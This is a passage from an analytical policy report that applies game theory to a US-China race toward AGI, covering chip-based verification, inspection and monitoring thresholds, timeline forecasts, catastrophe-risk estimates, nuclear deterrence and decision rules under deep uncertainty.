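Changing the price of computing power is another policy whose effect depends on conditions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, a higher price makes them safer only if performance scales faster with spending than safety does. Subsidizing a developer that is much more cautious than its competitors usually improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more cautious often reduces it. An official who wants to tax computing therefore needs to know how safety and performance scale with spending, which the two-speed matrix leaves out.

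Shared evidence of danger works only if it persuades both governments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 to remain an exchange of methods for testing models and reducing risks. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's. They cite as precedent the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which each government favored for its own reasons.

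Such an exchange could raise *c* for both governments. If that made restraint dominant, the exchange would be enough by itself. In a stag hunt with *c* = 3, however, each government would still need to think its rival at least two-thirds likely to hold back, and an exchange without checks gives it little reason to. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines might follow once the two sides had built some trust. Even this modest kind of exchange can fail. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade.

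### How often inspectors must catch cheating

In a stag hunt, verification works by raising *q*, the belief that the rival is holding back. At *c* = 3, inspections that raised *q* from 50 to 70 percent would change a government's best choice. At *c* = 1, no value of *q* would do so, and verification must instead make cheating unprofitable.

Suppose both countries agree to stay on baseline, and each will accelerate if it catches the other cheating. The threat is credible, since accelerating is the best response to an accelerating rival. Undetected cheating yields 7. Detected cheating leads both countries to accelerate and yields 5. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating has an expected payoff of

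7(1 − *d*) + 5*d* = 7 − 2*d*.

Complying yields 6, so a state gains nothing by cheating once *d* reaches one half. In general, the chance of detection must be at least 1 − *c*/*g*. The grim trigger has the same threshold when interim returns are zero, because a cheater again gains only if AGI arrives before the rival responds.

Inspectors need to catch 75 percent of violations at *c* = 0.5 and 25 percent at *c* = 1.5, so they have to be better when the two countries fear the technology less. A larger prize also raises the required rate. If the gap between first and second place were 16 instead of 8, inspectors would need to catch 75 percent of violations at *c* = 1.

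Other details of the agreement change the threshold too:

| Change to the example | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Detection comes late, and the cheater keeps a 60 percent chance of arriving first | 83% |
| Detection comes later still, and the cheater keeps a 65 percent chance | No rate is enough |
| Inspectors wrongly accuse a complying country 10 percent of the time | 55% |
| A detected cheater also pays a penalty of 2 | 25% |

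Late detection does the most damage, because even an inspector who catches every violation cannot deter cheating if the report comes after the cheater has built a sufficient lead. Repeated inspections help only if they take place before then. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of finding a violation, three inspections find it 49 percent of the time and four find it 59 percent.

### Guarantees built into AI chips

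Computer chips could do some of the inspecting. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee adds a secure processor to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that resists tampering. The processor can certify what the chip has done, or stop it from doing work that breaks agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on this technology, ask whether two powers would keep an agreement that relied on it. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses into an unrestricted race. Their model has four quantities:

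- *U(C)* is the value of an agreement that both sides keep, set at 1.
- *U(W)* is the value of winning an unrestricted race without a catastrophe.
- *P(doom)* is the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
- *P(W | D)* is the chance that the first country to cheat wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

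*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W | D)* < 1.

With *U(W)* at 1.5 and *P(doom)* at 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as a cheater's chance of winning is below 74 percent. Fast detection would keep that chance near 50 percent.

| *U(W)* | *P(doom)* | Agreement is stable if the cheater's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
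| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie base *P(doom)* partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure because a race without coordination should be more dangerous. They set *U(W)* at 1.5 as a compromise between states that value extra resources in proportion to the amount, for which it would be between 2 and 10, and states content with what they have, for which it would be near 1. The choice of *U(W)* matters more than the survey. When *P(doom)* is 10 percent and *U(W)* is above about 2.2, a country would break the agreement even with only a 50 percent chance of winning the race that followed.

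The paper mistakenly states that cheating is never beneficial once *P(doom)* exceeds 1/*U(W)*, but its stability condition gives a cutoff of 1 − 1/*U(W)*. The two cutoffs agree when *U(W)* is 2. When *U(W)* is 4, the correct cutoff is 75 percent and the paper's is 25 percent.

The model also requires a much lower detection rate for stability than the race matrix. In the running example, a country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance of arriving first, barely above the 74 percent limit. If detection restored even odds, a detection rate of about 4 percent would make the agreement stable, compared with 50 percent in the matrix. The rates differ because Aarne and Petrie's agreement ends the contest and preserves the balance of power, so its collapse into an even race would reduce each side's payoff by about a third. In the matrix, countries on baseline still compete for AGI, and mutual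 acceleration reduces each country's payoff by only a sixth. An analyst should therefore establish whether a proposed treaty would stop the race or only slow it down.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also favors stability. If losing to a rival were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit would fall from 74 to 61 percent.

#### Certifying compliance or enforcing it

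Under a verification-only agreement, chips report what they are used for but can still run any workload. Each side can respond quickly to cheating, which keeps *P(W | D)* low, but both would have large stocks of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden and dangerous race. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, which prevents ordinary cheating. But a state that discovered a way around the rules would have a large advantage while its rival's chips were still restricted. If the discovery gave it a 90 percent chance of winning, cheating would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.2, and the agreement would fail.

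Someone must also control the rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, major powers jointly sign every update, and each update expires after perhaps three months so that nobody can keep using old rules. If the powers could not agree on the next update, every chip would lock. Letting a majority extend the current rules would prevent this, but among three powers, two could then threaten the third.

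Inspectors would still need to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one in a thousand finished devices at random. This would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63 percent of the time, but a batch of 500 only 39 percent of the time. It would almost never catch a single compromised device, which might be enough for a thief to extract a powerful model.

A country that is far ahead may not want to join the agreement. With an 80 percent chance of winning, *U(W)* at 1.5 and *P(doom)* at 10 percent, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the agreement. The laggard expects only 0.27 from racing, so it could make concessions that raise the agreement's value to the leader by 8 percent or more and still do better than by racing.

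### How fast monitoring has to be

The detection threshold treats a cheater as either caught in time or not caught. Fudenberg and Koh study the delay itself in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm learns of its rival's decision to stop only after a random lag. In one of their examples, reading the rates as yearly ones, development raises a firm's profits by 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 25 percent. Firms discount future profits at 10 percent, and a race leads to disaster after one year on average. The payoffs, in years of current profit, are:

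- 10 if both stop now;
- 1.18 if both race until disaster;
- 0.74 for a firm that stops alone and whose rival never notices.

Compared with racing, a firm that stops first therefore risks 0.44 for a possible gain of almost 9. Even slow monitoring makes this worthwhile. If the average lag is below 15 years, both firms stop eventually in every equilibrium. With a longer lag, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. The general formula for the longest safe average lag is

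(risk of disaster − own profit growth + harm from the rival's progress) ÷ (discount rate × own profit growth).

If the yearly risk were 0.6 instead of 1, the limit would fall from 15 years to 7. As in the race matrix, a less dangerous technology requires better monitoring.

This result assumes that each firm knows its rival is rational. Suppose instead that each firm believes there is only an 8 percent chance that the other would ever stop. When the average lag is above about 2.3 years, stopping together at once is still an equilibrium, but so is racing until disaster. When the lag is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, because each then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

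Stopping first becomes worthwhile again when the detection lag falls below seven months. But with a six-month lag, the probability that two firms race forever, even though both are willing to stop, can still be as high as 90 percent. Instant detection lowers that maximum to 30 percent. In this example, cutting the lag from three years to 18 months could therefore do harm, and a government that doubted its rival's intentions would need monitoring fast enough to bring the lag below seven months.

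A practical way to shorten the lag is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, which is the first step in Amodei's plan. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, could track models before their release. That would make restraint possible over a wider range of risks, but it would not rule out joint racing.

### When inspection reveals too much

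If monitoring can deter cheating, rivals should agree to it much more often than they do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that agreements are rare because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons, for example, may also discover how best to attack it. The paper argues that fear of cheating cannot explain the shortage of agreements, since a state can prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors.

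In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. An agreement deters arming if

chance that cheating ends the deal × value that the deal saves ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming.

Closer monitoring raises the first term, but it may also give the monitoring state a military advantage. If that advantage is large enough, the monitoring state will break the deal to exploit it. Sometimes no level of inspection reveals enough to one side while remaining safe enough for the other.

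In the race matrix with *c* = 1, inspectors must catch at least half of all violations. Suppose they also learn things that help their own country's program and so reduce the inspected country's chance of arriving first. If that country refuses inspection, both countries accelerate and it gets 5. If it complies, it gets 6 minus 0.08 for each percentage point by which inspection reduces its chance of arriving first, so it will accept a reduction of at most 12.5 percentage points. A deal is possible if a 50 percent detection rate reduces that chance by 10 percentage points, but if the same rate reduces it by 15, the two countries cannot agree on any level of inspection.

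Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three historical cases, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

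The history favors limits on things rivals can observe without entering a laboratory. For AI, that suggests limiting large data centers rather than algorithms, though such limits would miss progress from using the same computers more efficiently.

A state's willingness to accept inspection can also change. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead to arms control. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. A deal that fails the test under one government may therefore be worth testing again when a new one takes over.

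#### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems look almost identical and both sectors depend on them. Inspectors who examine an AI model's code, training data and uses could learn a great deal about a country's army and economy, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about its conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

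They assume that verification requires access to the models. Aarne and Petrie propose to avoid this by having the chip certify that it has followed a rule, which in principle need not expose what it was computing. But a hidden flaw in the secure processor could let one country restrict another's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, with the device locking if the two disagreed. Whether AI belongs in the dead zone therefore depends partly on whether rivals can build hardware they both trust.

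Vaynman and Volpe instead propose making military AI easier to recognize. A cartel of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or keep decision records that people can check. Policy has created such differences before. American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles had similar launch sites in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets stayed above ground.

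Companies might join the cartel to keep access to government customers. Vaynman and Volpe note that the American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when it stood to lose $600 million a year from exclusion from regulated markets. States have less reason to comply when secrecy is valuable. A watermark identifies only the systems that carry it, and a government that wanted to hide a military program could leave it out, so the cartel would still need audits.

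Vaynman and Volpe themselves set demanding conditions. Reaching AGI first must not let a state eliminate its rivals, and no leader can be able to keep an advantage secret for long. In the race matrix, they mean a small gap between *A* and *B* and fast detection. These conditions already make mutual restraint easier, so the cartel is better suited to limiting particular AI-enabled weapons than to stopping a race for a decisive prize.

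## Choosing numbers for timelines, risk and first-mover advantage

The models take the arrival date of AGI, the shared cost and the first-mover advantage as inputs. An analyst can use a model to work out what follows if *A* − *B* is 8, but needs other evidence to tell whether it is 8 or 80. Most of the evidence available in late 2026 measures something slightly different from these inputs.

### When AGI might arrive

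Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and in October he suggested 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In September, Shane Legg, another co-founder, was still comfortable with a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

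Hassabis and Legg are forecasting different things. Legg's 2028 forecast is for minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Hassabis's AGI must have every human cognitive ability. One test he has proposed is whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). If minimal AGI came in 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, so Hassabis expects the harder milestone several years sooner than Legg.

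The detailed forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that 2027 will probably bring an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the team's timelines "haven't changed much". The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

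Broader panels expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, said 2047. Under the survey's strict definition, AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Most of the panel also had to agree that it existed.

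Wording greatly affects the answers in such surveys. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, notes that in the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Aarne and Petrie used, the median date was 2047 for machines doing all tasks and 2116 for automating all occupations. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points to another inconsistency. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance of AI doing every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5 percent chance of AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033.

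In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so past accuracy does not settle which forecasters to believe. The expert panel may be slow to adjust. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80 percent reliability, but one model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

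On the other side, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply. The two sides are partly looking at different companies, since METR's estimate is about Anthropic and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI and concludes that it will not arrive this decade.

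Forecasts also move together. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked prominent forecasters and found that most of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them sooner. A government that bases its policy on one month's median may have to revise it within the year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan should not fail whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

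### Turning a forecast into a yearly chance

The repeated game needs *p*, the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. An analyst can derive it from a forecast in four steps.

1. Choose a forecast whose definition fits the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues' AGI replaces human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, so a forecast for automating white-collar work fits better than one for automating AI research.
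2. Remove any condition. The expert panel's 25 percent chance by 2039 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considers 80 percent likely. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore about 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent. For the same reason, the overall chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s, although the panel's median date is 2050.
3. Spread the chance over the years. If AGI has a chance *F* of arriving within *n* years, the constant yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *F*)^(1/*n*). A 20 percent chance over the 13 years from 2027 to 2039 is 1.7 percent a year.
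4. Choose the length of a round, which is the time a country needs to notice its rival's acceleration and respond. Then *p* is (1 − yearly chance)^(length in years).

The table treats Hassabis's range as a 50 percent chance within two and a half years, and the time left before 2028 as one year.

| Forecast | Yearly chance of arrival | *p* with six-month rounds | *p* with two-year rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
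| Lifland and colleagues, high end | 65% | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end | 35% | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Hassabis | 24% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 1.7% | 0.99 | 0.97 |

In the running example at *c* = 1 with no interim returns, a threat of permanent acceleration sustains restraint only if *p* exceeds 0.5. Every forecast in the table meets this condition with six-month rounds, but neither of Lifland and colleagues' figures does with two-year rounds. A government that can respond quickly therefore has less need to settle the argument about timelines.

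A constant yearly chance is a simplification. The experts' answers imply a chance of 1.7 percent a year until 2039 and 2.6 percent a year from then until 2050. Someone who expects AGI in two to three years probably puts the chance well below 24 percent in the first year and well above it in the third. If the models' results depend on how the chance changes over time, the analyst should enter a separate chance for each year.

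### What belongs in the shared cost

The shared cost is a probability multiplied by a loss:

*c* = extra chance of catastrophe caused by accelerating × loss to each country.

If the loss is 20 and the acceleration gain *g* is 2, the game changes when the extra chance reaches 10 percent. With an estimate of 5 percent, *c* is 1 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, while with an estimate of 15 percent, *c* is 3 and the game is a stag hunt.

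Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: a rival may pull ahead, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI. The first does not belong in *c*, because the matrix already gives the loser *B* instead of *A*. Including it would count one country's loss twice and treat it as a loss to both.

The value of *c* should include war only to the extent that acceleration makes war more likely. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, harder to contain.

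Loss of control belongs in *c* on the same terms. A race would leave less time, money and staff for safety research. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to work on safety together.

Leaving out one of these dangers can change the game. Suppose acceleration raises the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points, with a loss of 20, and the chance of war by 10 points, with a loss of 15. Losing control then adds 1 to *c*, and war adds 1.5. Either danger alone would leave the race a prisoner's dilemma, but together they bring *c* to 2.5, which makes the race a stag hunt.

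### What surveys of catastrophe risk measure

The 2023 survey of AI researchers, which produced the median of about 5 percent that Aarne and Petrie used, also found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues cite these figures to support their 15 percent chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe. They chose a number above the median because their definition of catastrophe also includes outcomes short of extinction, such as permanent loss of control and irreversible damage to global institutions. They also cite an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent.

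Their choice is defensible, but the surveys do not determine it. If half of researchers give *at least* 10 percent, the median could be just 10 percent, and the finding gives little reason to prefer 15 percent to 8 or 25. Roussel and colleagues themselves warn that the surveys are subject to significant uncertainty about the underlying models.

The survey answers also estimate the total risk, while *c* depends on how much acceleration adds to it. An official who thinks that careful development carries a 5 percent risk and hurried development 15 percent should enter the difference, 10 percentage points, which in the example lies exactly on the boundary between the two games. Roussel and colleagues avoid the subtraction by assuming that a state that pauses runs no risk.

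Other questions in the same survey are less closely related to *c*. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent of the researchers thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI could exist without causing a disaster, so an analyst cannot use that number as the probability of one.

The form of a question can affect the answers more than what the respondents know. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people had to give a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". With a loss of 20, the first answer would make *c* equal to 1 and the second would make it practically zero. AI researchers may be less sensitive to the format, but the 69-year gap between their answers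 about tasks and occupations gives little reason to assume so.

Nobody has surveyed governments about the size of the loss, which matters as much as its probability. The probability at which the game changes is *g* divided by the loss, so it falls from 10 percent to 5 percent if the loss is 40, and to 2 percent if it is 100. An official who puts the loss from extinction at 100 can therefore accept the surveys' lowest common figure, 5 percent, and still conclude that the race is a stag hunt.

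### How far ahead the leader is

ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones is a starting point. Any such figure should be used carefully, because a laboratory's unreleased models may be more advanced than its public ones, and test scores do not measure progress toward AGI.

The size of a lead affects the odds of arriving first, and its duration affects the gap between *A* and *B*. Suppose, for illustration, that each month as the only country with AGI is worth 1 point, and that the second country then catches up completely. A three-month lead makes *A* − *B* equal to 3 and *g* equal to 0.75, while a seven-month lead makes them 7 and 1.75. At *c* = 1, the race is a stag hunt if the lead is shorter than four months and a prisoner's dilemma if it is longer. If ChinaTalk's estimate still held when AGI arrived, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma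 at 1 point per month but a stag hunt at half a point.

Theft could shorten the lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

Faster research could make a lead of the same length more valuable. If a leader now makes what used to be two months of progress each month, a rival three months behind is missing what used to be six months of work. An analyst should therefore record both the length of a lead in months and the amount of progress it represents.

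### Whether AGI would overcome nuclear deterrence

These calculations assume that the second country catches up. *A* − *B* would be much larger if the first country could use AGI to dominate its rival permanently. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that nuclear weapons would probably prevent this.

Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its army and economy. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares old conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear conflicts to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A much richer country can lose such an auction if its rival cares more about the outcome.

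To escape this situation, the country with AGI would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon doubts that it could do either:

- A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance.
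- The rival could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its forces at random. AGI cannot predict a coin toss if it lacks the information that determines the result.
- Even a perfect missile defense would not stop bombs that agents had smuggled into a city or left on the seabed near a port.

Fearon does expect some military gains. A country with AGI might take disputed territory of limited value, or disable American forces in the region early in an attack on Taiwan. But it would still have to build and learn to use any new weapon AGI designed, which would take time and give rivals a chance to respond. Fearon therefore thinks the advantage of coming first is too small to justify a costly race or a preventive attack.

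This argument concerns *A* − *B* and hardly affects *c*. Fearon takes no position on loss of control, and worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups to make biological or chemical weapons. If acceleration made attacks with these weapons more likely, it would add to the shared cost.

Rendall and colleagues are less willing to set limits on superintelligence. They note that other analysts fear AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers or build a leakproof missile defense. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas asking how humans could defeat them. Fearon argues that unlimited speculation gives policymakers no guidance, because the possible threats would be endless and nobody could protect against them. Racing to acquire such powers would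 also make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

Fearon's case is strong for systems that must work through factories, sensors and armies, and weaker for a superintelligence whose methods nobody can foresee. An analyst can represent this doubt by giving decisive advantage a probability. If *A* − *B* is 4 when nuclear deterrence survives and 84 when it fails, a 5 percent chance of failure gives an average of 8, as in the running example. The average is 4 if there is no chance of failure and 20 if the chance is 20 percent. At *c* = 3, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of failure exceeds 10 percent. Two advisers who both think deterrence would very probably survive could therefore disagree about which game the countries are in.

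As with preventive attack, leaders' choices depend on the probability they believe, so Fearon's argument would make restraint easier only if officials in Washington and Beijing accepted it.

### Testing how much the numbers matter

Since every input is uncertain, the analyst should find out which ones affect the recommendation. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. In the one-shot game, a country should hold back if *qc* exceeds *g*, which written out in full is

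*q* × extra risk × loss > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

Suppose the extra risk is 15 percent, the loss is 20, and the government is 80 percent confident that its rival will show restraint, while *x* and the gap have their usual values of 0.25 and 8. The left side is then 2.4 and the right side is 2, so the country should hold back.

The simplest test changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed:

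| Input | Starting value | Accelerating becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of catastrophe | 15% | Below 12.5% |
| Loss | 20 | Below 16.7 |
| Gap between first and second place | 8 | Above 9.6 |
| Chance that a restrained country still wins, *x* | 0.25 | Below 0.20 |
| Confidence in the rival's restraint, *q* | 80% | Below 67% |

The advice to hold back is fragile because every boundary is close to its starting value and the evidence on risk falls on both sides of the risk boundary. If the loss were 100, the advice would hold for any extra risk above 2.5 percent, or any gap below 48. An official who believes the loss is that large can reasonably stop arguing about whether the risk is 10 or 15 percent.

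Changing one input at a time can also miss a problem. If the extra risk is 13 percent instead of 15, the country should still hold back, because 2.08 exceeds 2. If the gap is 9 instead of 8, it should hold back too, because 2.4 exceeds 2.25. If both changes are right, 2.08 is less than 2.25 and the country should accelerate. A second table therefore varies the risk and the gap together, with the other inputs at their starting values:

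| Extra risk | Hold back if the gap is | Stag hunt with too little trust if the gap is | Prisoner's dilemma if the gap is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 3.2 | 3.2 to 4 | Above 4 |
| 10% | Below 6.4 | 6.4 to 8 | Above 8 |
| 15% | Below 9.6 | 9.6 to 12 | Above 12 |
| 25% | Below 16 | 16 to 20 | Above 20 |

In the middle range, better verification could change the decision by raising *q* alone. To the right of that range, changing the decision would require changing the payoffs.

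Some combinations in such a table are more plausible than others. A more powerful AGI might double both the prize and the loss. The two sides of the test would then be 4.8 and 4, so the country should still hold back. Doubling only the gap would reverse the advice. Shorter timelines may also raise the extra risk by leaving less time for safety research, even though the arrival date does not appear in the one-shot test. The analyst should therefore change related inputs together. Where nobody can agree on the inputs' probabilities, the analyst should use a decision rule that does not need probabilities.

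One input can also do two jobs. Roussel and colleagues map their four worlds by varying the capability gap and the cost of losing control, but keep the 15 percent risk fixed. In their formulas, that number is both the chance of catastrophe and the amount of speed that a state gains by racing. For evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and uncertainty of 0.1, changing it has these effects:

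| Risk taken by a racing state | Racing is the only stable outcome below a cost of | Both states pause without needing trust above a cost of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause possible at a lower cost, but it also makes a state that pauses alone much more likely to lose. Raising the estimate from 15 to 30 percent therefore widens the range in which the states have to trust each other. The estimate represents both the chance of catastrophe and the gain in speed, so an official who wants to know only the effect of a more dangerous technology should give each its own number.

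## Comparing strategies when the probabilities are unknown

Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers would change a recommendation, but a government may have to act before anyone agrees on those numbers. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, calls this condition *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes the problem, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Governments face all three problems when they make AGI policy.

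An analyst can compare strategies across scenarios without knowing the probabilities. In the table below, each row is a strategy and each column is a state of the world, which the government neither knows nor chooses. Hedging means continuing frontier research while spending heavily on testing and emergency plans. The payoffs are illustrative and do not come from the running example.

| | AGI is near and controllable | AGI is near and dangerous | AGI is distant |
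|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerate** | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| **Hedge** | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| **Restrain** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The scenario table has only one player, the government, although it is laid out like a payoff matrix. In RAND's race model, every outcome depends on two countries' choices, and an analyst can work out what the rival will do from the rival's payoffs. An analyst can't predict which column of the scenario table will occur in the same way, because nature determines the column and has no payoffs. The table therefore has no equilibrium, and the government needs a decision rule to choose a strategy.

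### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

The expected-value rule is to choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff. If we ignore the distant scenario for now and let *p* be the probability that AGI is controllable, the expected payoffs are 20*p* − 10 for accelerating, 6*p* for hedging and 4 − 3*p* for restraint. Accelerating is best when *p* is above 5/7 (about 71 percent), restraint is best when *p* is below 4/9 (about 44 percent), and hedging is best in between.

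Nobody knows *p*. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk of disaster, which would put *p* at 85 percent and favor accelerating. But if an accelerating country lost 50 points in the disaster instead of 10, *p* would have to exceed 93 percent for accelerating to be the better choice.

Treating all three scenarios as equally likely does not remove the difficulty, because the advice then depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. With three scenarios, hedging has the highest average payoff, 3.3, against 2.7 for restraint and 0.7 for accelerating. If the analyst splits the dangerous scenario into two, a loss of control and a war, with the same payoffs in each, restraint has the highest average, 3, against 2.5 for hedging and −2 for accelerating.

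*Maximin* needs no probabilities. The government finds the worst payoff for each strategy and chooses the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −10 for accelerating, 0 for hedging and 1 for restraint, so it chooses restraint. The rule suits a decision-maker whose priority is avoiding disaster, but it ignores every payoff except the worst in each row. Here it favors restraint over hedging for a one-point advantage in the worst case, although hedging would yield 5 points more if AGI were controllable. It would make the same choice even if the dangerous scenario had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

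*Minimax regret* compares each strategy's payoff in a scenario with the best payoff the government could have had in that scenario. The difference is the *regret*, and the government chooses the strategy whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest.

| | Near and controllable | Near and dangerous | Distant | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerate** | 0 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| **Hedge** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
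| **Restrain** | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Under this rule, the government hedges. The rule accounts for missed opportunities as well as disasters, and it appeals to officials who expect their successors to judge them in hindsight.

However, the statistician L. J. Savage, who set out the rule, recommended it when people are vague about probabilities but certain that some strategy's largest loss is acceptably small. The second condition may fail if the possible losses include human extinction. Lempert and colleagues list other faults that Savage described. A group using the rule gives a view the same importance whether one member holds it or fifty do, and members can manipulate the result by misreporting how much weight they give each future.

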